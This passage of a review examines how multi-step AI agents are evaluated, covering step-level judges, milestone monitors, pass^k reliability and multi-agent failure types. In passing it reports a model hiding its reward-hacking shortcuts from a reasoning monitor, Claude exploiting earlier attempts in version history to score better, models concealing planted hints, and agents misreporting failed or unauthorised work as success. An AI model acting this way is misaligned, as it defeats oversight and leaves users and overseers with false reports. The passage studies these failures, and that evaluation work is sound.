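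Only 2.9% of search spans contained an error, compared with 60.5% of those in which the agent decided between candidates and 51.8% of those in which it wrote the final answer. Wang and colleagues conclude that agents go wrong mainly in using information rather than searching for it. Their definition of an error contributes to this pattern, though, because a poor search counts as an error only once the agent commits to something based on it.

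To test judges, they selected 1,000 of the runs with errors, averaging 12 spans each. They measured performance by F1, which combines precision P (the share of flagged spans that were errors) and recall R (the share of errors that the judge flagged):

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

They compared a judge that reads the whole run once with their own method, *DRIFT*, which follows the agent's claims through the run:

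1. It lists each claim that the agent makes, where the claim first appears, and which later spans rely on it.
2. It checks whether the evidence in the run supports the claim directly, supports it weakly, is missing or contradicts it.
3. It flags the spans that commit to or reuse a badly supported claim in a way that affects the answer.

| Judge | F1, one reading | F1, *DRIFT* | First error found, one reading | First error found, *DRIFT* |
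|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 21.9% | 54.9% | 11.3% | 24.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 33.9% | 52.5% | 14.9% | 20.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 22.5% | 50.5% | 10.3% | 23.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 31.0% | 48.4% | 15.7% | 19.9% |

The improvement in F1 is large, but some of it may come from the third step, which repeats the annotators' definition of an error almost word for word. A simpler judge given the same definition might achieve part of the same improvement. More elaborate software alone was not enough, since doing the same job inside the coding tools Codex and Claude Code improved the models' results slightly in some cases and worsened them in others.

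Finding the first error remained difficult. On the 400 hardest runs, the best result with *DRIFT* was 12.0%, compared with about 8% for picking one of 12 spans at random. That result is much lower than the 65.8% in Fan and colleagues' test, partly because every run here contained an error, so a judge could not get credit for recognizing that a run had none.

One run shows why the first error is hard to find. The question described a snooker match through a long list of conditions. The agent settled early on the 2021 UK Championship final without checking them all. Several spans later, it used the year the winner turned professional to satisfy a condition about the loser. Most of the simpler judges flagged this contradiction but missed the early commitment that led to it, which had looked like any other promising lead at the time.

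### Drift across steps

One objection to all scoring of this kind is that a run can go off course even when every step looks acceptable. Wei, Ni and colleagues (2026) call this "silent semantic drift" in *Step-level Optimization for Efficient Computer-use Agents*. For example, an agent operating a computer may open the wrong settings page and then fill it in sensibly, so each action fits the one before it but not what the user wanted.

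The evidence that such drift is common is only indirect. Wei and colleagues found that a considerable share of failed runs ended with the agent declaring the task finished. Drift would produce this result, but so would a single wrong click that the agent never noticed.

Combining step scores into a single score for the run can be misleading. If a run gets the score of its worst step, a run with twenty slightly poor steps scores higher than one with a single bad step that the agent soon repaired. Averaging the scores can also hide failure. Among the models whose runs Fan and colleagues labelled, the smallest had the lowest success rate but a fairly high share of correct steps, because it tended to give up early on difficult tasks, before it could make many mistakes.

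A better approach is to judge longer stretches of work. In Wei and colleagues' system, a small monitoring model detects milestones, points where the agent seems to have completed a meaningful part of the task. At each milestone, a stronger model receives the user's request, everything the agent wrote and did since the last milestone, and screenshots from the start and end of that stretch. It then checks whether the work is moving towards the goal and whether the result matches what the user intended. If either check fails, a stronger agent takes over.

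In the emissions run, a milestone check after the reader's step would have compared the user's question about 2025 with the page dated 2024, which no agent after the planner had done. The check would have let the developer notice the problem, but not identify which step was at fault.

Wei and colleagues report that their system succeeded about as often as a large model working alone, at up to 74.6% lower cost. That is encouraging, but the system also included a second monitor for agents stuck in a loop, so the result doesn't measure how much drift the milestone checks caught.

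Another option is to let each step inherit the errors it depends on, as Fan and colleagues' rubric does. To test this, they had judges score each step independently instead and used the scores to choose among runs as before. The success rate fell from 64.2% to 50.9% with DeepSeek-V3.2 as a thinking judge and from 58.5% to 52.8% with Gemini, but it rose from 49.1% to 52.8% with DeepSeek's non-thinking version. Inheritance seems to help only if the judge is good at following how errors spread, though this conclusion is tentative because the test had only 53 questions.

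### Written reasoning as evidence

A judge will naturally read the reasoning that many models write out before they act, but that reasoning may not be what produced the decision. Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) reported that models often used a hint planted in a question without mentioning it in their reasoning.

Training can make this worse. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts, meaning ways of satisfying the grader without properly doing the task, to a model's written reasoning. According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), language about shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning over the course of training. Meanwhile, features of the solutions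 that suggest a shortcut became 26% more common, and the share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

If the number of shortcuts also grew by 26%, then every 100 at the start became 126 by the end, and the number left unmentioned rose from about 11 to 46. Anyone monitoring the model by counting suspicious words would have concluded that the problem had shrunk by more than half.

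In a comparable run where the grader could no longer see the reasoning, the model kept discussing shortcuts about as often as before. This supports Google's explanation that the penalty caused the change. The evidence comes from one small run that was not part of any released model, so the size of the effect may differ elsewhere. The reasoning remained somewhat useful, since the model still mentioned nearly two-thirds of its shortcuts at the end. Google cites the episode as an example of why it does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

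A model may also be partly committed to an action before it writes anything. *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (Aghzal, Geva and colleagues, 2026) studied a small model that had to choose from a list of the actions available on a web page. In 32.6% of cases, the model invented an action that was not on the list, such as typing into a search box that didn't exist. The researchers trained a simple classifier on the model's internal activity at the end of the prompt, before it had written anything. Given one case that led to an invented action and one that didn't, the classifier ranked the first higher 80% of the time.

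When the researchers shifted the internal activity in the direction the classifier had learned, they corrected 85% of the invented actions and spoiled 7% of the valid ones. This shows that the activity influenced the choice of action. The classifier's result alone could not show this, because the classifier might only have been recognising difficult pages. A small change in how the prompt listed the actions removed much of this effect, which makes the method hard to rely on. Aghzal and colleagues also found no small group of components responsible for the errors.

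One response is to compare the stated reasons with the actions. Bi and colleagues have an LLM judge read a step's stated purpose and the tool call that follows, then decide whether the call fits that purpose, whether the tool is suitable and whether the action advances the task. If the emissions searcher had written that it would open the 2025 report but opened the 2024 one, this check should catch the mismatch. It would not catch a false reason that fits the action, which a model that hides its shortcuts might write.

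Judges can also rely less on stated reasons. *DRIFT* mostly checks whether the evidence in the run supports a claim, which doesn't depend on why the agent made it. This is enough to show that a conclusion was unsupported, but sometimes the agent's reasons themselves matter. In a study of harmful behaviour by AI agents, Anthropic notes that a model that fails to recognise a harm needs different safeguards from one that recognises it and goes ahead. Its investigators treat the written reasoning cautiously and look at how the behaviour changes in similar runs or when they alter part of the set-up.

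The same approach can test an ordinary stated reason. Suppose the searcher wrote that it chose the 2024 report because it was the newest in the results. A developer could add the 2025 report to those results and restart the run from that step many times. If the searcher still usually opened the 2024 report, its stated reason did not determine its choice.

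## Why a chain is harder to evaluate than a single answer

A test made up of single answers, such as a list of arithmetic problems, is fairly easy to mark. Everyone gets the same questions, the marker compares each answer with a key, and the marks add up to a score. This relies on four assumptions:

- The test's designers choose the input in advance.
- There is one output to grade.
- There is a reference answer to compare it with.
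- The scores of the parts combine into a score for the whole.

All four break down, at least partly, when an agent works through a chain of dependent decisions. Single answers can be hard to grade too. Jackson and Khan, of the Vector Institute in Canada, note that testing a language model already means looking for invented facts, bias and unsafe replies. Agents have all these problems, and their use of tools adds more.

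### Inputs that depend on earlier choices

In the emissions run, the developer controls only the user's question. The searcher works from whatever the planner wrote, and the reader works from whatever report the searcher opened. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) describes how each action changes the environment the agent must respond to next. Two agents that start with the same task can therefore face different problems by the third step, so their scores at that step aren't comparable.

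Such a comparison can even favour a weaker agent, if it gives up before the difficult steps. Khanal and colleagues looked for "meltdowns", in which an agent's tool use suddenly becomes disorganised, and found the highest rates, up to 19%, among the strongest models. They attribute this to the more ambitious plans these models attempt. That is plausible, but they detected meltdowns by looking for a jump in the variety of recent tool calls, which a sensible change of approach could also produce.

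The agent also determines how many steps there are to grade. A run of 50 actions may come from a long task, or from a short one in which the agent kept failing at the same point. To separate the two, Wang, Bai and colleagues define a task's intrinsic horizon, H*, as the smallest number of useful actions that would complete it. H* is 8 for finding and buying wireless headphones under $200, no matter how many actions a particular agent takes.

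Simulated users add more variation. In the customer-service benchmark *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), a language model plays the customer, so the customer's next message depends on what the agent just said. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) gives its simulated users facts that they reveal only if the agent asks. An agent that doesn't ask has to do the rest of the task with less information.

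An evaluator can compare agents more fairly by giving them all the same recorded history and grading only the next step. But this measures how well each agent continues a run it didn't produce, and leaves out the situations that its own earlier decisions would have led to.

Earlier runs can also affect the input. In some internal tests, Anthropic found that Claude gained an unfair advantage by reading previous attempts in the code's version history. Each run therefore needs a clean copy of the environment.

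### Harm that leaves a clean result

A single wrong answer does nothing until someone relies on it, but an agent can do harm at any step. *AgenTest* (Quan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an airline agent that Alice asks to add a bag to Bob's reservation. The agent doesn't check who owns the reservation, charges Bob's credit card and reports success. A reservation with one more bag is a valid database entry, so checking the final state doesn't reveal the error.

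Quan and colleagues tested how common this is, using simulated agents for an airline, a shop and a phone company. They collected business rules from the agents' instructions, the descriptions of their tools and general knowledge of each business, then turned each rule into a test with a starting situation, a triggering event and a required behaviour. When a run broke the rule, the final state alone could not reveal it in 60% of cases with one underlying model and 59% with another. In 42% and 37% of cases, the database had not changed. In the others, the agent had written something that a rule-abiding agent could also have written, as it did with Bob's bag.

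These are percentages of the runs that broke a rule, not of all runs. The simulated users also followed strategies designed to expose violations. When users behaved normally by the study's default settings, the first model broke the rule under test in only 1.2% of runs, compared with 7.7% across all its runs. The study is therefore good evidence that checks of the final state miss many violations, but weak evidence of how often ordinary customers would encounter one.

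Yao and colleagues recognised this limit when they designed their benchmark. They note that an agent could break the shop's policy by processing a return without the customer's explicit confirmation and still pass their check.

A broader check of the outcome catches some of these cases. Li, Ko and colleagues compare the whole final state with what the task required, so a run fails if the agent also changed another customer's record. But an evaluator can't tell from the final state whether the customer agreed before or after the agent acted, and has to look at the order of events.

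One way to do this is to list the checks that a run required and measure how many happened in time. Wang and colleagues, whose *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* examined failed runs by teams, define this coverage as

coverage = required checks that ran before their deadline / all required checks

If the emissions team had to compare the figure with the page and confirm its year before answering, the failed run's coverage would be 1/2, because only one of the two checks ran. The measure counts only whether a check ran, so coverage would be 1 even if a checker looked at the year and wrongly approved the figure. Wang and colleagues recommend reporting coverage separately for each type of requirement, because many easy checks could otherwise hide a missing one.

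### Valid paths that nobody expected

The emissions question has a reference answer, but the searcher can reach it by several valid routes. It could find the 2025 figure in that year's report, in a later report that repeats it, or in a regulator's database. A grader that accepts only the 2025 report would wrongly fail the other two routes.

The expected outcome may also be too narrow. Anthropic describes a flight-booking task on which its model Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the airline's policy. The test recorded a failure, although Anthropic considers the model's solution better for the user. An airline might object to that solution, so whether the test was wrong depends partly on whose interests the agent should serve. Cao and colleagues found other faults in *τ-bench*, including simulated customers whose behaviour produced accidental successes and task definitions that left out legitimate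 approaches.

Yao and colleagues tried to prevent ambiguity by writing each customer's instructions so that the company's policy allowed only one final state of the database. They also ran each retail task more than 40 times to find instructions that allowed more than one. This makes grading quick and objective, but it excludes tasks with several acceptable outcomes, which real customers presumably bring often.

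Faults in grading can affect scores more than differences between models do. Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a benchmark about reproducing published research. An Anthropic researcher then found several problems, including a grader that rejected "96.12" when the expected answer was "96.124991…". After Anthropic fixed these problems and gave the model less restrictive software to work in, the score rose to 95%. Anthropic reports the two changes together, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from fairer grading.

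An evaluator can write rules that apply to every path instead of prescribing one. "Get confirmation before cancelling" is such a rule, and it leaves the agent free to do everything else its own way. Quan and colleagues use rules like this in their tests. The rules themselves can be wrong, however. Human reviewers judged 88% of the 551 automatically written rules correct. One of the incorrect rules forbade duplicate items in an exchange, which the shop's tool explicitly allowed. Reviewers confirmed 82.6% of the violations that the automatic grader reported, so about one report in six was a false alarm.

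### Combining the scores of components

Developers often test a system's components separately because this is quicker than running the whole system. Suppose each of five agents does its job correctly 95% of the time, and the final answer is right only if all five do. If their failures are independent, the system succeeds about 77% of the time (0.95^5).

Without independence, the component scores give only a range. If pᵢ is the success rate of component i, then

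1 − Σ(1 − pᵢ) ≤ chance that all succeed ≤ the smallest pᵢ

If five agents each succeed in 95% of runs, the team's success rate can be anywhere from 75% to 95%. It is 75% if no two agents ever fail in the same run, because each then spoils a different 5% of runs. It is 95% if all five fail in the same runs, perhaps because the supplier's report is in a language that none of them reads well. Errors tend to cluster, so the true rate is probably somewhat above the 77% expected if the agents failed independently.

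The overlap also determines how much improving one agent helps the team. The table shows the effect of making one of the five agents perfect.

| How failures overlap | Team's success rate | After perfecting one agent |
|---|---|---|
| Never in the same run | 75% | 80% |
| Independent | 77% | 81% |
| Always in the same run | 95% | 95% |

In the last row, perfecting one agent achieves nothing, because the other four still fail in those runs. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026), a review of 164 scholarly works and many practitioners' accounts, reports that improvements developers measure in one layer of a system often fail to improve its final results. Failures that overlap like this may be one reason.

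Even the lower limit of 75% holds only if the agents receive the kinds of input the developer tested them on. The emissions checker might score 95% on a test that included many miscopied numbers but no pages from the wrong year. Suppose 10% of the inputs to each of the last four agents are of a kind missing from its tests, and each agent handles only 30% of these correctly. Each of the four then succeeds 0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 30% = 88.5% of the time. If failures are independent, the team succeeds 0.95 × 0.885^4 ≈ 58% of the time, and in the worst case 49%.

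A team can also do better than its components. If the searcher opens the wrong report 5% of the time and the checker catches 95% of these mistakes, a wrong report gets through only once in 400 runs. The developer can learn little from the components' scores without knowing which components depend on each other and which can correct each other.

Steps that are each acceptable can add up to a violation. Quan and colleagues, for example, looked for agents that issue several compensation vouchers for the same incident. Each voucher would pass a separate check, but together they exceed the limit. Testing rules separately can also miss violations. Their own method tests one rule at a time, and although it had a test for every rule involved, it missed 20 violations with one model and 25 with the other that three other test suites found. Most of these violations occurred in long tasks with several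 goals, such as booking a flight and asking for compensation in the same conversation.

Partial credit depends directly on adding up parts. Khanal and colleagues give each subtask a weight wᵢ, with the weights adding up to 1:

score = Σ wᵢ × (1 if subtask i is correct, otherwise 0)

In one of their programming tasks, finding the cause of a slow database query earns 0.25, a fix that reduces the number of queries earns 0.35, and keeping the data intact and passing the tests earn 0.20 each. Anthropic also recommends partial credit, because a support agent that identifies the problem and verifies the customer but fails to issue the refund is better than one that fails immediately. Partial credit is a good way to measure progress when few runs succeed completely, but it assumes that a finished part is worth something without the others. If finding the right year were one of five equally weighted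 subtasks, the emissions team could miss it, score 80%, and still give the user a false answer.

### Failures of coordination and design

A team of agents can fail even if each agent would pass its own test. For example, in the run where an orchestrator ordered a click on a control that didn't exist, the browsing agent clicked on something unrelated. Ma and colleagues consider it inappropriate to blame either agent alone. A test of the orchestrator would probably check whether its plans are sensible, and a test of the browsing agent would give it instructions it can carry out. Neither test would include the impossible instruction that caused the failure.

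A developer could either make the browsing agent report missing controls or give the orchestrator an accurate list of what is on the page. The first fix is probably more useful, since an orchestrator can give many kinds of impossible instructions.

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known classification of such failures. It sorts the failures in 1,642 traces into 14 types and three broad categories. The examples in the table are from the emissions team.

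| Category | Share of failures | Example |
|---|---|---|
| System design | 44.2% | The checker's instructions don't mention the year |
| Misalignment between agents | 32.3% | The reader doesn't tell the checker which year the figure is for |
| Task verification | 23.5% | The checker approves a figure that doesn't answer the question |

In one reported case of misalignment between agents, an agent that handled phone tools knew the required username format but didn't tell its supervisor agent. The supervisor didn't ask, and the login kept failing. Each agent had part of what the team needed, so testing either agent's knowledge on its own would not have predicted the failure.

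These categories describe what observers saw in a trace, and the same run can belong in all three, as the emissions run does. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* reports high agreement between the experts who developed the labels (0.88, where 1 is perfect), but agreement doesn't show that the labels capture the causes. An experiment by Cemri and colleagues gives better evidence that design matters, because they changed only one team's workflow and its success rate rose by 9.4%.

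The design of a single agent can also be at fault. In the study by Quan and colleagues, agents using the first model broke 89 rules, 45 of which appeared nowhere in the agents' instructions or tool descriptions. One such rule was that only the owner of a reservation may change it. Quan and colleagues treat breaking an unwritten rule as a defect of the whole agent, which the developer might repair by adding an instruction or building a check into the tool. A better model might guess the rule, but developers shouldn't rely on that.

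Other failures occur only when agents see each other's work. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Pitre, Hou and colleagues, 2026) examines 3,211 failed runs in which agents discussed a problem over several rounds. In most of them, the agents corrected mistakes poorly or made poor group decisions, such as dropping a correct minority answer, rather than making an isolated mistake in the first round. Many of the failures appeared after the agents first saw each other's replies. The sample contained only failures, so it can't show how often seeing those replies helped.

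*Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a case in which the later agents in a fixed sequence settled on a confident probability without checking that the earlier ones had found any real evidence.

When agents work for different people, a step may have no single score. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) examines agents that each hold private information on behalf of someone else, and finds that the same act can serve one person loyally and fail another. Some failures it lists have no equivalent in the classification by Cemri and colleagues, which covers agents that share a workspace.

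Component scores also go out of date. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) warns that a new version of one agent's model can fundamentally change how the whole team behaves. A developer who replaces the searcher's model should therefore test the checker again, even if the checker itself hasn't changed.

### Succeeding every time

Agents often succeed in one run and fail in the next, so a single run says little about how dependable they are. Yao and colleagues introduced a measure called pass^k, which is the chance that k runs of the same task all succeed, averaged over tasks. If an evaluator runs a task n times and c of the runs succeed, the estimate for that task is

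C(c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs out of n. With 6 successes in 10 runs and k = 2, there are 45 possible pairs of runs, and 15 of them contain two successes. The estimate is 1/3.

An average success rate doesn't determine pass^k. The table shows three agents that all succeed 60% of the time on average.

| Success rate on each task | pass^8 |
|---|---|
| 60% on every task | 2% |
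| 90% on half of the tasks, 30% on the other half | 22% |
| 100% on six tasks in ten, 0% on the rest | 60% |

If an agent averages 60% on a set of tasks, its pass^8, the chance that it completes a task in all eight independent attempts, can be anywhere from about 1.7% (0.6^8) to 60%. In the original τ-bench study, GPT-4o averaged about 61% on retail tasks and had a pass^8 of about 25%.

Li, Ko and colleagues ran newer models 20 times on each of 507 business tasks, such as changing a booking or updating an insurance claim.

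| Model | Average success rate | pass^20 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 47.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% | 46.9% |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 17.6% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 51.7% | 10.9% |

GPT-6 Astra and Kimi-K3 have almost the same average, but GPT-6 Astra succeeded every time on far more tasks. A company could find out which tasks those are and give the others to people. Kimi-K3's failures are spread over more tasks, so the company could safely give it fewer tasks.

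A similar-looking measure, pass@k, is the chance that at least one of k runs succeeds. Qwen3.8-27B solved 89.4% of the tasks at least once in 20 attempts. That would be useful in programming, where tests can identify the attempt that works, but it is of little use in customer service, where every failed attempt may affect a real customer. If an agent never succeeds in 100 attempts, Anthropic advises checking the task first, because with the best models the task is usually broken.

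The formula for pass^k assumes that runs are interchangeable. Wang and colleagues point out that this holds only if earlier attempts leave the outside world unchanged for later ones. The measure also counts any run that passes the outcome check as a success, even if it concealed a violation. In the customer-service runs that Cao and colleagues re-examined, pass^4 ranged from 18% to 58%, depending on model and type of task. When they excluded successes that concealed a violation, it fell to between 2% and 24%.

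### Whether long reasoning is any different

One objection is that a single answer can also come from a chain. A reasoning model may write thousands of words before it replies, and an early mistake can ruin the result. Each part depends on what came before, so the inputs to later steps aren't fixed, and adding up the steps' scores doesn't give a score for the answer.

Methods for judging individual steps developed largely on written solutions to mathematics problems. While a model is only reasoning, nothing outside it changes, so the evaluator can give every model the same question, compare the answers with the same key, and throw away a bad attempt and ask again. But if an agent has issued a refund or sent an email along the way, throwing away the attempt doesn't undo it.

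The important distinction is therefore whether a chain affects the world, regardless of how many models it involves. Sometimes the reasoning is also part of what has to be evaluated, because it is itself the product. A mathematical proof, for instance, has to be right at every step, so checking its final statement isn't enough.

The number of steps is not a good guide to how hard a task is to evaluate, or even to how hard it is to do. Wang, Bai and colleagues note that a robot may perform a single movement reliably but fail completely when a task takes three in a row, while web agents can handle about as many steps.

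### Whether checking the outcome is enough

The other objection is that most of these difficulties disappear if the evaluator looks only at the result. The user wanted to know whether emissions were under the limit, and probably doesn't care which report the searcher opened first. An outcome check allows any route to the result, which is the main reason for Anthropic's advice to grade results rather than paths. It is also easy to repeat and doesn't require experts to agree about which step was wrong.

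Checking the outcome can also be stricter than reading the steps. Li, Ko and colleagues found that many failed runs ended normally after valid changes to the company's records. A judge who checked only whether the tool calls were valid and the messages sounded reasonable would have passed many of them. These runs failed the check of the final records because a required change was missing or wrong.

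An outcome check is usually the best choice for a first comparison of agents, or for a task whose result shows everything that matters. It fails when the result doesn't show something important, such as whether the customer gave permission. A more thorough check helps only if the final state contains some evidence of the missing fact.

Checking only the final answer also fails when an agent is right by luck. Jackson and Khan asked an agent whether average Airbnb prices differed significantly between New York's boroughs. The agent retrieved the means and standard deviations but not the number of listings in each borough, so it ran a statistical test with an invented sample size of 5, the number of boroughs. The code ran without an error, and the agent reported the result confidently. Since the question has only two possible answers, a meaningless test could easily produce the right one. Jackson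 and Khan therefore use code to check the numbers and three LLM judges to check the method, and an answer has to pass both.

Some tasks have no result that everyone would grade the same way. Anthropic gives the example of research reports, where experts may disagree about whether a summary is comprehensive and the right answer changes as new information appears. In other tasks, the result comes too late. Learning that an agent emailed confidential files to the wrong person helps improve the next version, but a check before the agent sent the email would have prevented the harm.

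Anthropic also doesn't take scores at face value until someone has read some of the transcripts, according to its guide, because a failed run may be the fault of the grader. Developers also can't tell from a low score what to repair. For that, hamel.dev recommends collecting many failed runs and counting them in a table by the last stage that worked and the first stage that failed. In its example, 12 runs failed between writing a database query and running it, and only 2 failed between choosing a tool and planning a calendar entry.

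Such a table is easy to make and shows where failures are most frequent. But it records only the first failure in each run, which isn't always the one most worth fixing.
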